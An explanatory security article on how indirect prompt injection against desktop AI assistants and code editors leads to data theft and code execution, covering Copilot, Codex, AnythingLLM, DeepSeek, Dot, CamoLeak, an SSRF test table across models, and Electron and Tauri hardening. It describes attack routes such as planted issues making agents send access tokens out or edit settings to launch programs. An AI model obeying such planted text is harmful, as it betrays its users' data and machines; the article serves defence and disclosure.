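# How prompt injection in desktop AI assistants and AI code editors leads to control of the user's computer

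## What an application shell does and how injected text reaches it

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. In a chatbot on a web page, the usual damage is a bad answer. Desktop AI assistants and AI code editors run on the user's own computer, where they open files, change settings and start programs. An attacker who steers the model there may be able to run code of their choice with the user's rights, which is called host compromise.

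A language model only takes in text and returns text, so it can't act on the user's computer by itself. Another program, the application shell, collects the input, sends it to the model, shows the reply and carries out whatever the reply requests. For a desktop assistant, the shell is nearly everything the user installs. For an attack to succeed, planted text has to reach the model and change its output, and the shell then has to do something harmful with that output.

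The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, UK National Cyber Security Centre, 2025). At first people mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and Abdelnabi (2023) showed that an attacker could instead plant instructions in material that an application was likely to fetch for itself. Their attacks worked against Bing's GPT-4 chat and against code-completion engines.

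### The parts of a desktop assistant

An agent is a model that can call tools, such as a terminal or a file editor, and act over several steps. OpenAI's coding agent Codex is a good example because one of its engineers has described it step by step. Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* that the model usually runs on a remote server, which the program on the user's machine reaches over the internet. The local program keeps a settings file in the user's home folder, shows the conversation, and holds the tools. One tool starts new processes on the computer, and others search the web or keep a plan. The user can add more tools through Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, programs that offer tools or data to an assistant through a common protocol and often run on the same machine.

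When the user types a request, Codex builds a prompt from the tool definitions, standing instructions, a note on the agent's permissions, the current folder and, last, the user's message. The model returns either a reply for the user or a request for a tool call. If it requests a tool call, Codex runs it, adds the result to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces an ordinary reply, which Bolin notes could take hundreds of tool calls. Codex also sends the history back to the model with each new message. A planted sentence that enters through one tool result can therefore stay in the prompt for many rounds, even after the user has forgotten the file it came from.

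Code editors gather even more. A user of VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, might ask in one line what a bug report is about. According to GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections*, before that line leaves the machine, the editor adds relevant files from the open project, details about the user and the files in use, and the definitions of all available tools. Those tools can read files, edit them and run arbitrary terminal commands. Some require the user's approval first, but reading a file generally doesn't, because approving every small step would be tedious.

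Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Your AI, My Shell* that an editor's agent may act with the same privileges as the editor, which are normally the user's. A sandbox (limits that a browser or operating system enforces on what a process may read, write or start) can narrow these privileges, but it may cover only part of the application shell. Codex, for example, applies its sandbox to its own terminal tool and leaves MCP servers to set their own limits.

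Many desktop assistants use a web-view framework such as Electron, which displays the program's interface as a web page and runs a separate process that can use the operating system. The model's replies in the chat window therefore become part of a web page inside a desktop program.

### Why instructions and data arrive in one stream

The US standards institute NIST (2025) distinguishes direct from indirect injection by who carries it out. In a direct injection, the attacker is the system's primary user, who types in the instructions. In an indirect injection, a third party plants instructions in something the system will read later, and the primary user is often the victim. Nearly all injection threats to desktop users are indirect, since people seldom attack their own computers.

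*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) distinguishes jailbreaking, which means getting a model to break its safety policies, from prompt injection, which means getting a model or application to treat attacker-controlled content as instructions. An injected request to write a file may break no safety policy, and would be ordinary if the user had made it.

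David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in their CV with an instruction to approve the application. This is an indirect injection because the recruiter meant the CV as data, but the model treats the hidden line as an instruction.

SQL injection is an older version of this problem that programmers have largely solved. In SQL injection, text that a visitor types into a web form reaches a database as part of a command. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database can never interpret the text as a command. David C argues that current language models have no equivalent. A model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing in that process marks some of the text as instructions and the rest as data. He thinks it quite possible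 that nobody will ever solve the problem completely.

VS Code sends system messages, the user's request and tool results as separate labelled items. But GitHub explains that on the server these are "blended into a single text prompt". Developers can train a model to give some labels more weight than others. This helps, but the model only tends to respect the difference, whereas a database enforces it. In GitHub's tests, tool results could mislead GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 into doing something quite different from what the user had asked. Those models are old now, and how well newer ones resist depends on the test, but they still receive everything as a single stream of text.

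### Where planted text gets in

Liu and colleagues assume an attacker who has no access to the developer's machine and can only alter something the developer will later import. Such an attacker is weak by the usual standards of computer security, but still has many places to put injected text.

- Files in a repository (a shared project folder, usually one that the developer has copied from the internet). Rule files are the most exposed of these. They hold coding conventions that the editor loads as standing instructions, and developers often take them from public collections. The attacker's text then arrives already dressed as guidance to the model.
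- File names. Tenable's *CVE-2025-36730* (2025) describes a flaw in version 1.10.7 of the AI code editor Windsurf, which added a file's name to the user's prompt, where the model could take it for an instruction. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* reports the same thing in version 0.28.0 of GitHub's assistant for VS Code, though it didn't work on every attempt.
- Issues and pull requests, meaning the bug reports and proposed changes attached to a project. On a public project, strangers can usually write them.
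- Web pages. NIST notes that attackers can hide instructions in parts of a page that a person doesn't see, or plant a short one that merely sends the model to a second page with more.
- Documents and emails, such as the CV above.
- Tool replies. Much of the above reaches an agent in this form, because the agent calls a tool to fetch it. An MCP server can also return hostile text of its own, and the description of its tools enters the prompt before anyone has called them.

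A shell that checks text arriving by one of these routes may not check another. File names, for example, are easy to overlook because few people would think of them as messages.

### From a planted sentence to the operating system

Suppose a project's readme file contains an instruction for any AI assistant to mention parrots. A user opens the project and asks for a summary. The shell reads the file and puts its contents in the prompt. The model returns a decent summary that ends with a remark about parrots. The injection has succeeded, but it has only produced some text in the shell's memory and has done nothing to the computer.

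The effect of that text depends on where the shell sends it. A point in a program where data takes effect is called a sink. The chat window is one sink, where the shell displays the summary, including the mention of parrots, as part of a page. If the planted sentence instead asks for a note about parrots in the project folder, the model returns a tool call with a file name and contents. The shell passes these to the operating system, which writes a new file to the disk. The note is harmless, but a stranger's text caused the shell to create it.

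In the first of the two main routes from a model's output to the machine, the shell displays the output as web content. If the shell inserts this untrusted text without cleaning it, the page may run any script the text contains, which is called cross-site scripting (XSS). On an ordinary website the damage is mostly limited to that site, but a desktop program may let the page call functions that open files or start processes. A script in the chat window can then use those functions to run code on the computer.

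In the second route, which needs no web page, the shell carries out the model's output as a tool call or a file write. A terminal tool runs the text as a command immediately. The effect of a file edit depends on which program reads the file next. If an outsider can get code to run on a machine by either route, security advisories call this remote code execution (RCE).

*LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), describes both routes. In its examples, XSS occurs when a browser interprets code written by the model, and RCE occurs when model output goes directly into a system shell, which is the operating system's command interpreter, not the application shell. OWASP advises treating the model like any other user and checking its output before passing it on.

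The harm an injection can do depends heavily on the sink, as an example from MITRE's *CWE-1427* shows. A program asks a chatbot to explain the difference between two catalogue entries, and an attacker adds a request for a pirate poem about a parrot. The injection works, and the chatbot writes the poem. But the program encodes the reply before displaying it, so a browser would show any script in it as plain characters instead of running it. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang make the general point that the same string can be harmless in a sandboxed chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database.

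### How public records describe a flaw

Almost every advisory uses three abbreviations. A CVE Record identifies one publicly disclosed vulnerability, so that people know they are discussing the same one, according to the CVE Program's *About CVE*. MITRE publishes the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of types of weakness. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10. In version 3, NIST counts scores of 4.0 to 6.9 as medium, 7.0 to 8.9 as high, and 9.0 or above as critical.

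The Windsurf file-name flaw is CVE-2025-36730, and CIRCL's *Windsurf Prompt Injection via Filename* (2025) lists its type as CWE-1427, the entry for prompt injection. Its severity is less clear. Tenable lists it at 6 under CVSS version 2, 3.5 under version 3 and 4.6 under version 4. The version 3 score is for a network attack by someone who already has high privileges, while the version 4 score is for a local attack that needs none. Both readings are defensible, since the attacker may be far away but the file has to be on the victim's disk. So small differences between the scores of such flaws probably don't mean much.

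The type labels also need care, because MITRE warns that an indirect injection may have a different root cause from the one CWE-1427 describes, such as a program trusting a third-party source it shouldn't have. An attack that began with planted text may therefore be labelled by the last flaw in the chain. This could partly explain a mismatch in OWASP's August 2026 ranking. Practitioners put prompt injection first among the risks to language-model applications, but it would have missed the top ten on raw incident counts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP's explanation is that teams defend hard against injection, so fewer clean exploits reach public databases.

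### A misled answer, stolen data and host compromise

The term "prompt injection vulnerability" describes only how an attack begins, and reports often don't distinguish between the things an attacker can gain from it. MITRE calls the consequences "entirely contextual" and lists offensive wording and remote code execution under the same entry. NIST's "integrity" category likewise covers both a false summary and an agent that performs the attacker's task.

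In the mildest outcome, the injected text only changes the model's answer. The model gives a wrong summary, leaves something out or recommends a bad product. The answer can still do harm if it sends the user to a page with malware, but the attacker then has to persuade the user, who may notice.

Stolen data is worse, and an attacker can take it without running code on the machine. A flaw in the code-hosting platform GitLab, which GCVE's *CWE-1427* lists as CVE-2024-3303, let an attacker use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue. The flaw did not put anyone's laptop at risk, and GitLab fixed it in versions 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2.

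In May 2025, GitHub tested three attacks on VS Code, each of which began when the user asked the assistant about a planted issue. In two of them, the agent read an access token from a local file and sent it to an outside website without asking the user. One relied on a faulty check of which web addresses to trust, and the other on a built-in browser tool that opened external sites freely. Either leak could seriously harm the victim, since a token lets its holder act under the victim's name, but the attacker had not run any program on the computer. In the third attack, the agent changed a settings file, the editor reloaded it at once, and the calculator program opened before the researcher could review the edit. Researchers traditionally open a calculator as harmless proof of host compromise, because an attacker who can start it can usually start other programs. VS Code now asks before it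 opens new addresses and no longer lets the agent edit files outside the project folder.

Even remote code execution (RCE) doesn't always give an attacker control of the user's computer. In November 2026 CIRCL had a record of a flaw in Kiro Web, a coding agent from Amazon's cloud division. With certain models, an attacker could run arbitrary commands by planting content that the agent repeated to the user. The record lists the flaw as both prompt injection and operating-system command injection, and Amazon has fixed it. The commands ran in a development environment hosted in Amazon's cloud, so they may have exposed the subscriber's code and credentials there, but the subscriber's own computer was not the target.

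## Rendering model output as web content

When a desktop assistant's chat window is a web page, the shell has to convert each reply into HTML, the language of web pages, to display it. Browsers use special characters, such as angle brackets and quotation marks, to distinguish HTML tags from ordinary text, so a reply that contains these characters can lead to XSS.

On an ordinary website, an attacker has to submit the harmful text, but *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) notes that a language model produces that text itself. Developers may then treat it as their own program's output, even though the model could be repeating a stranger's text.

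### From tokens to a page

An assistant's reply may include formatting and images as well as text. The reply arrives a token at a time, and the shell usually shows it as it arrives so that the user doesn't have to wait. Each time more text comes in, the shell appends it and redraws the reply. Until it is drawn, the reply is only a string in memory and can't do anything. The shell has to check the whole reply at every redraw, because an HTML tag may start in one piece and end in the next, and checking each piece separately could miss it.

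Next, the shell converts the reply to HTML. Models usually write in Markdown, a simple notation in which, for example, asterisks around a word make it bold. For the parrot picture, the Markdown contains a web address and a short description. The converter puts each in quotation marks as an attribute of an HTML image tag. A secure converter also escapes the description, replacing special characters with codes that the browser displays but doesn't act on. Without escaping, a quotation mark in the description can end the attribute early, and the browser reads the rest as more attributes. Some HTML attributes hold scripts, so the description can include code that the browser runs.

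A sanitiser then removes anything in the HTML that could run. Socket's *dompurify* gives an example in which DOMPurify, a widely used sanitiser, removes a script attached to an image and keeps the image. Escaping the whole reply would be simpler and would also stop scripts, but according to OWASP's *Cross Site Scripting Prevention Cheat Sheet*, it would break the formatting, so the user would see tags instead of bold words. If the shell leaves out the sanitiser, one mistake in the converter can let a script through.

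Finally, the browser inserts the result into the page, either as plain text, which never runs, or as HTML, which may contain code that runs. React, a popular toolkit for building web pages, inserts plain text by default. To insert HTML, a developer has to use `dangerouslySetInnerHTML`, and OWASP warns against using it on unsanitised HTML. A chat window that gets finished HTML from a Markdown converter needs this feature or something like it, so React's default protection doesn't apply to the model's text.

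DeepSeek's web chat had a flaw of this kind in 2024. Embrace The Red's *DeepSeek AI* describes how the security researcher Johann Rehberger asked the model for a list of XSS examples and the page ran one of them. He then showed that an uploaded document could make the model write a script that read the user's session token, which is enough to take over the account. The document contained the script only in encoded form, so a filter that looked for scripts in uploads could have missed it. DeepSeek fixed the flaw about a day after he reported it. The page was open in an ordinary browser, so the attack could reach only the DeepSeek account.

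### AnythingLLM Desktop and the reply in progress

Mintplex Labs' AnythingLLM lets people chat with a model about their own documents. According to Wiz's *CVE-2026-32626*, in March 2026 researchers Jingcheng Yang, Zhengyu Liu and Jianjun Chen disclosed a flaw in its desktop program that let a model's reply run code on the user's computer. The flaw affects versions 1.11.1 and earlier.

*CVE-2026-32626 Detail*, the entry in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), traces the flaw to two mistakes. The developers' own rule for converting Markdown images put the image description into the HTML without escaping it. The component that displayed saved messages then passed the HTML through a sanitiser, DOMPurify, but the component that displayed replies as they arrived did not. A script hidden in an image description could therefore run before the model had finished its answer, and because of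 insecure Electron settings, the script could then run code on the computer.

The attack worked with the program's default settings. An attacker had to get text into something the model would read and repeat, such as a document, and the user only had to chat as usual.

Because the program sanitised saved messages, its failure to sanitise incoming replies was probably harder to notice. A developer who searched the chat code for a sanitiser would have found one, and a tester who reopened an old conversation would have seen a clean message. When a reply was complete, the program presumably displayed it as a saved message, without the script, but the script had already run. A test would have caught the flaw only if it checked the reply while it was still arriving.

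Tenable's *CVE-2026-32626* (2026) gives a critical CVSS score of 9.6. MITRE's *AnythingLLM has a Streaming Phase XSS to RCE via LLM Response Injection* (2026) gives 9.7 for the same inputs. Both scores include a requirement for user action, which asking the assistant a question satisfies. MITRE and NVD classify the flaw as CWE-79, the entry for XSS, rather than as prompt injection.

There is little sign that anyone has used the flaw in a real attack. In a note dated 16 March 2026 in MITRE's record, the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists no known exploitation. Tenable lists an EPSS score of about 0.15%, an estimate of the chance that attackers will exploit the flaw in the next 30 days.

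Mintplex Labs fixed the flaw in version 1.11.2 by adding DOMPurify to the component that displays replies as they arrive. But the image rule still didn't escape descriptions, so the program was only safe if every component that used the rule also ran the sanitiser. The component for chart captions didn't, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-41318* (2026), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software. These captions come from the text that the model writes around a request to draw a chart. AnythingLLM stores conversations on a server, so in a shared workspace the script could run in the browser of every other user who opened that conversation. This flaw scored 5.4, and Mintplex Labs fixed it in version 1.12.1.

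AnythingLLM had similar flaws in 2024. OSV's *CVE-2024-3570* (2024) describes stored XSS through the chatbot's replies. Its title mentions taking over an administrator's account, so its severity score of 0 seems too low. OSV's *CVE-2024-3166* (2024) concerns a feature that fetched web pages into a workspace. A script from such a page could run in the program, and on the desktop it could also run code on the computer. That flaw also scored 9.6, almost two years before the one in arriving replies.

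### Diagrams, formulas and previews

A parser is the part of a program that reads a string and works out its structure. A chat window that shows only formatted text needs one parser for Markdown and another for HTML. Many assistants also show diagrams, formulas and file previews, and each of these can add another parser with its own rules about what counts as text.

For a diagram, the model writes a description in a special notation, and a library turns it into a drawing. The drawing is often in SVG, an image format made of tags, like HTML, that can contain links and scripts. For a formula, a library may produce MathML, a tag language for mathematics. These libraries often run after the sanitiser, so what they add to the page is not checked. The desktop assistant DeepChat, for instance, had a flaw in how it drew diagrams.

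A preview of a web page may need scripts to work, so a sanitiser that removes them would break the page. The shell has to isolate the preview from the rest of the program instead, so that its scripts can run without reaching anything important.

Browsers also read HTML and SVG by different rules. In HTML, a browser treats whatever is inside a style tag as plain text, but inside SVG it reads the same characters as further tags. A string can therefore be harmless under one set of rules and active under the other. This makes sanitising difficult, because a sanitiser usually reads the HTML, cleans it and writes it out as a string, which the browser then reads again. Launchpad's *CVE 2020-26870* describes a flaw in DOMPurify before version 2.0.17 in which the second reading gave a different structure from the first. Content that the sanitiser had checked under HTML's rules ended up under MathML's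 rules, where it could run.

A related problem, disclosed in March 2026, affects DOMPurify versions 3.1.3 to 3.3.1 and is fixed in 3.3.2, according to Fluid Attacks' *DOMPurify mXSS via Re-Contextualization*. The sanitiser's output was harmless by itself, but if a program placed it inside certain other HTML tags, the browser read it differently and ran a script. Fluid Attacks' *Reflected cross-site scripting (XSS) In dompurify* gives the root cause as the change of context after sanitising, so the fault lies partly in the program that makes the change. An assistant that shows no diagrams or formulas can avoid some of this risk by turning off SVG and MathML, which DOMPurify allows by default.

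### Leaks through remote images

An image can leak data even if no script runs. When a page contains an image from another website, the browser requests it automatically, and the request includes the image's full address. If planted text causes a model to put private data into that address, the data reaches the attacker's server as soon as the reply appears, without the user clicking on anything. Sanitisers normally allow such images because web pages ordinarily show images from other sites.

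GitHub Copilot Chat in VS Code had this flaw in 2024. For a demonstration in Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot Chat*, Rehberger hid instructions in a source code file. When the user asked Copilot about the file, the reply contained an image whose address included details from the conversation. Rehberger reported the flaw on 25 February and learned of a fix on 12 June.

*GitHub Copilot Chat* (Willison, 2024) explains that a chat program is vulnerable if it displays Markdown images and can see both private data and untrusted text. It lists earlier cases in ChatGPT, Google Bard, Writer.com, Amazon Q and Google NotebookLM. Willison understood that, after GitHub's fix, Copilot Chat would no longer load images from untrusted domains, while Rehberger thought it had stopped displaying Markdown images altogether.

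This difference mattered in a later flaw in Copilot Chat on GitHub's website. Legit Security's *CamoLeak* reports that in June 2025 a researcher found that a hidden comment in a pull request could make the assistant leak code from the reader's private repositories. GitHub's site allowed images only from GitHub's own domains, but one of those domains belonged to a proxy, a server that fetches outside images for the page. The proxy accepted only addresses that GitHub had signed, to stop anyone from making up an address containing stolen data. The researcher got around this by preparing a set of signed addresses beforehand, so that the model's choice of images carried the data. By 14 August 2025, GitHub had fixed the flaw by turning off all images in Copilot Chat.

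CamoLeak scored 9.6, the same as the AnythingLLM flaw, although it didn't give attackers control of anyone's computer. Readers therefore can't tell from the score whether a flaw leads to host compromise.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) calls image leaks well known but still tests for them. In its test, planted text asks an agent to put an image and a link in its report and fill in the user's details. The agent gets a partial mark if it includes the image and link but leaves the details blank, because the page would still contact the attacker's server. AIRA, the research agent in the test, gave the planted links their own section in its report.

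### Classic web flaws behind a language model

XSS is one of several old web flaws that a model's output can trigger. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, cover eight of them, including SQL injection and command injection. They argue that the model usually carries the attacker's text to a part of the program that would have been unsafe anyway, rather than creating the flaw. For five of the eight, they draw on cases that others had documented, such as Rehberger's DeepSeek example for XSS. They constructed the other three by analogy.

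Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tested only one of the eight, server-side request forgery, in which an outsider gets a server to send a request to an address the outsider can't reach directly. They built a concert-information site, TicketOracle, with a chat assistant that could fetch any web address. An administration service on the same machine accepted requests only from that machine, so the assistant could use it but the public couldn't.

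In April 2026 they ran four direct attacks, in which the attacker typed the request into the chat. One checked whether a service was running on the machine, one read private user records, and one made a change such as deleting a user. The fourth, a "blind" attack, also made a change, but the assistant received an empty response. In a fifth attack, the instruction was in a concert review that the assistant read while answering somebody else's question. They tried each attack ten times on seven models. They then repeated the tests with a hardened prompt that listed the permitted addresses and told the model to refuse all others, and this prompt stopped every direct attack. The table shows the number of successes out of ten, with the ordinary prompt unless stated otherwise.

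| Model | Check for a service | Read records | Make a change | Blind change | Planted review | Planted review, hardened prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
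| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The program was the same for every model, so the large differences must come from the models. The hardened prompt also made Llama more vulnerable to the planted review, possibly because the review was worded as an addition to the list of permitted addresses, which fit a prompt that already contained such a list. The list was only an instruction to the model, and the tool that fetched the addresses didn't enforce it.

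The numbers are less precise than they look because all ten attempts took place in one conversation, where an early refusal or success could influence the later ones. The tool was also unsafe by design, so the experiment couldn't test the claim that the flaw usually lies in the program and not the model. That claim rests on the documented cases. The results also don't show how often XSS would succeed, which Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian leave to future work. A model that refuses to fetch an administrator's page might still repeat an odd image description, because the request doesn't look forbidden.

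### Escaping, sanitising and content security policy

Escaping is the simplest defence and works well for text that needs no formatting, such as a file name or an image description. Escaping in the image rule would have prevented both of AnythingLLM's 2026 flaws. OWASP recommends choosing the escaping method based on where the text will go. Escaping doesn't help when a program puts untrusted text into an attribute that holds a script, because the browser turns the escape codes back into the original characters before running the script. It also can't stop an image leak, since an escaped address still works.

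*Shifting from Injection to Interaction* also suggests making the model answer in a fixed format such as JSON, which separates a reply into named fields. This makes the reply easier to check, but a field can still contain HTML, so the shell has to escape or sanitise it before display.

Sanitising is the right defence for replies that need formatting, but it has to come after the last transformation. If a shell sanitises the Markdown and then converts it to HTML, the converter can create a script that wasn't there when the sanitiser ran. Code that later adds links or diagrams to the clean HTML can do the same. OWASP warns that changing content after sanitising can easily undo the protection, and that developers must keep the sanitiser up to date because people regularly find bypasses. A sanitiser also can't protect a component that doesn't call it, and both of AnythingLLM's 2026 flaws were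 in such components.

A content security policy is a page's set of rules for which scripts, images and other content the browser may load. A strict policy can block a script even if the shell failed to escape or sanitise it. It can also limit images to trusted domains, which stops the simplest image leaks. OWASP recommends it only as an extra layer, partly because developers often make mistakes in writing the rules. CamoLeak got past a strict policy because all its requests went to a domain that GitHub trusted. Image rules also don't block links. Legit Security's researcher first had Copilot put the stolen data in a link, which worked if the user clicked it.

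The browser feature Trusted Types can protect a component whose developers forgot to sanitise model output. When a page turns it on, the browser refuses to insert an ordinary string as HTML and accepts only content that has passed through an approved function, which can run the sanitiser. OWASP counts it among the few controls that remove whole classes of XSS. Electron is built on Chromium, which supports Trusted Types, so a desktop assistant that uses Electron could turn it on. It would probably have stopped AnythingLLM from inserting unsanitised replies as HTML. It would not stop data leaking through an image, because loading a remote image needs no script.

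## How web-view frameworks separate the page from the operating system

A script that gets past the sanitiser and runs in a chat window can read the conversation. The web-view framework, and how the shell's developers set it up, determine whether the script can also read the user's files or start a program.

In a browser tab, the script could do little to the user's computer. A web page has no function for starting a program, and it can open only the files that the user picks. The browser's same-origin policy stops one site's scripts from reading another site's data. The browser also runs the page in a sandboxed process, so an attacker who exploits a flaw in the browser's code still has to break out of the sandbox. Browsers need these limits because people use them to open pages that strangers wrote.

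A desktop program's page usually comes from the program's own developers, who want it to save files and read settings, and web-view frameworks let it do so. CodeNote's *A 2026 Audit of Famous Electron Apps* (2026) lists Claude Desktop, Codex, ChatGPT for Windows and VS Code as using Electron, one such framework. According to Electron's *Security*, JavaScript in an Electron program can use the file system and the command line, so displaying arbitrary untrusted content is "a severe security risk that Electron is not intended to handle".

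A chat window's own files are installed with the program, but the model's replies may contain text from untrusted sources. Much of Electron's advice concerns "remote content", meaning pages from the internet, so a developer could easily conclude that it doesn't apply to a chat window.

### Renderer, preload script and main process

Electron combines Chromium, the open-source browser Google bases Chrome on, with Node.js, which lets JavaScript read files, open network connections and start other programs. Electron's *Process Model* explains how a program separates the two. One main process starts first, runs Node.js and opens the windows. Each window has its own renderer process, which draws the page and runs its scripts. By default, those scripts can't use Node.js.

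The page still needs help from the operating system. For example, when the user clicks a button to save a conversation, the page can't write to the disk, so it calls a save function. This function sends a message to the main process, which writes the file. The save function comes from the preload script, developer code that runs in the renderer before the page loads and has more privileges than the page. The preload script gives the page a chosen set of functions, called the inter-process communication (IPC) bridge.

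An Electron program can also start utility processes for background work such as network requests. These run Node.js too, so an attacker who gets code into one of them can access the operating system directly.

A script hidden in a model's reply would run in the renderer, as part of the page. Electron can't distinguish it from the developers' own scripts, so the script can call every function the page can. If the bridge only saves conversations to one folder, the script can do little more than save unwanted conversations.

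### Node.js access, context isolation and the sandbox

Three settings on each window determine how well this separation works.

The `nodeIntegration` setting gives the page's scripts direct access to Node.js. With it on, an injected script can start a program without using the bridge. Electron's developers turned it off by default in version 5.0, in 2019, for security reasons.

The `contextIsolation` setting keeps the page's scripts and the preload script in separate JavaScript environments. Without it, they share JavaScript's built-in functions, which any script can replace. An injected script could replace the standard function for reading JSON with its own version, which would receive whatever the preload script passed to it and might give the attacker access to the preload script's privileges. With isolation on, the replacement affects only the page. Isolation has been on by default since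 version 12.0, in 2021, and Electron recommends it even for windows that have no Node.js access.

The renderer sandbox uses the operating system to limit the whole process. Electron's *Process Sandboxing* explains that a sandboxed process can freely use only processor time and memory, and has to go through a more privileged process for almost everything else. The other two settings control which functions a script can find, while the sandbox still helps if an attacker exploits a flaw in Chromium and takes over the renderer. Electron has sandboxed renderers by default since version 20, released in 2022.

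Electron's safe defaults don't protect a program that overrides them. Electron's *Breach to Barrier* says that many programs, especially older ones, may still contain a line that disables the sandbox or enables Node.js in the page. Such a line stays in effect through every upgrade until somebody removes it. Turning on `nodeIntegration` also turns off the sandbox for that window, according to Electron, unless the developers have set the sandbox separately. Insecure Electron settings let a script in an AnythingLLM reply run code on the computer.

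Even with all three settings at their safe values, a script in the page can read the conversation, leak it through an image address and call bridge functions. If one of those functions runs any command it receives, the script can run commands on the user's computer without bypassing the settings.

### Dot and direct access to Node.js

Dot, a desktop program for chatting with a language model, had about the simplest flaw of this kind. According to OSV's *CVE-2024-57783* (2025), Dot inserted the user's messages and the model's replies into the page as HTML, in a window whose scripts could use Node.js. A script in a reply could therefore run commands on the computer without relying on an unusual parser bug or a careless bridge function.

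Either mistake alone would have been much less serious. If Dot had sanitised the replies, the script would not have run. If the window had used Electron's default settings, the script would have run but had no direct way to start a program. Dot came out several years after Electron 5.0, so its developers probably turned on Node.js access themselves. This is a tempting shortcut because it lets the page open files without the developers having to write a bridge.

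INCIBE's *CVE-2024-57783* (2025) classifies the flaw in Dot as XSS and gives it a severity score of 8.1. The AnythingLLM flaw, which has much the same outcome, scored 9.6. Dot's score is lower because its record rates the attack as local and difficult, though it still rates the damage as high in every category.

The fixed version is unclear because the flaw's description lists versions through 0.9.3 as affected, while OSV lists 0.9.3 as both the last affected version and the fixed one. It is safer to assume that 0.9.3 is vulnerable.

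### Electron's security checklist

Electron's developers publish a checklist of 19 recommendations, eight of which are now defaults. Three of the eight are the settings described above. The other five keep the same-origin policy on, stop secure pages from loading insecure scripts, leave two groups of experimental browser features off, and prevent embedded pages from opening new windows.

The remaining eleven depend on the developer. Several matter a great deal to a chat window, because a model's reply can contain links. If a link replaces the program's page with an attacker's website, that website may be able to call the same bridge functions as the original page. Electron advises developers to block navigation altogether or limit it to known addresses. They should also use a proper address parser, because a check that looks only at the beginning of an address can accept a longer domain name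 that belongs to the attacker. New windows carry a similar risk, so the program should refuse any that it doesn't expect.

Assistants can avoid both problems by opening links in the user's ordinary browser. Electron's function for this, `shell.openExternal`, passes the address to the operating system, which opens web addresses in the browser but can open other types of address in other programs. Electron warns that an attacker can use this to run commands. The shell therefore has to check that a link is a web address before passing it on.

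Many programs load their local pages with the `file://` protocol, which in Electron lets the page read every file on the computer. An injected script could then read private files even if the developers had set everything else correctly. Electron recommends a custom protocol that serves only the program's own files.

Electron also automatically approves every permission request, such as a request to send notifications, unless the developers write their own rule, whereas a browser asks the user first. Developers who show outside websites in their program need to change this default.

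The checklist also recommends that the main process check where each message came from, because embedded frames can send it messages too. The main process should also check that the settings of any embedded web view are safe, because a script in the page can create one with its own settings. Other recommendations are encrypted connections, a strict content security policy, and a review of Electron's "fuses", which are switches that developers set when they package the program. Some fuses let other software on the computer run commands through the program, and most programs don't need them. The tool Electronegativity can search a program's code for many of these mistakes.

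The last of the eleven is to use a current version of Electron, because the framework that enforces the settings can have flaws of its own. Averlon's *CVE-2026-34775* describes one in which background scripts, called workers, could receive Node.js access in windows where the developers had denied it. It affected only programs that had turned on Node.js for workers somewhere, and the maintainers fixed it in versions 41.0.0, 40.8.4, 39.8.4 and 38.8.6. Another flaw, which NVD published in April 2026, could let an attacker's script run on macOS when the user agreed to move a program to the Applications folder. It was fixed in versions 41.0.0-beta.8, 40.8.0, 39.8.1 and 38.8.6. Few programs were likely to meet the conditions for either flaw, but developers can't fix such flaws by choosing better settings.

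### Tauri's permissions

Tauri is an alternative to Electron that does not include Node.js. The privileged part is a compiled program, written mainly in Rust, and the page runs in the operating system's web view instead of a bundled copy of Chromium. The page uses the operating system by calling named commands in the privileged part.

Tauri has had a detailed permission system since version 2, released in 2024. A permission allows the page to call a command, and a scope can limit what that command can access, for example to one folder. A capability grants a set of permissions to particular windows. An assistant's developers could let the chat window read files in one project folder and let only the settings window change the configuration. Tauri's standard plugins, which handle common jobs such as opening files, block any call unless a capability allows it.

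In Electron, developers have to write similar checks themselves for each function on the bridge. Tauri's approach makes it easier to see what each window can do. If a developer forgets to grant a plugin permission, the feature doesn't work, which is much safer than leaving access open by mistake.

But Tauri grants permissions to a window, so a script injected into that window has them too. If the chat window may start any program, so may a script in a model's reply. Every window can also call the commands that the developers write themselves, unless the developers bring those commands under the permission system. Tauri doesn't restrict what the Rust code does after it receives a call, and a scope has no effect if the command's code fails to check it. The permission system also doesn't prevent XSS, so a Tauri program needs to sanitise replies just as an Electron program does.

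### How attacks pass from process to process

A program with safe settings still has to pass messages between its processes. *Buzz to Boom* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looked for flaws that let an attacker's data travel through these messages to a function that can run commands.

The attacks begin with a link. Many desktop programs register their own type of web address, so clicking such a link in the browser opens the program and passes it data. In the reference manager Paperlib, a malicious link could make the main process call an internal function that made a utility process fetch text from the attacker's server. The renderer displayed the text as HTML, and a script in it could start a program because the window had Node.js access enabled and context isolation disabled. Paperlib's developers have fixed the flaw.

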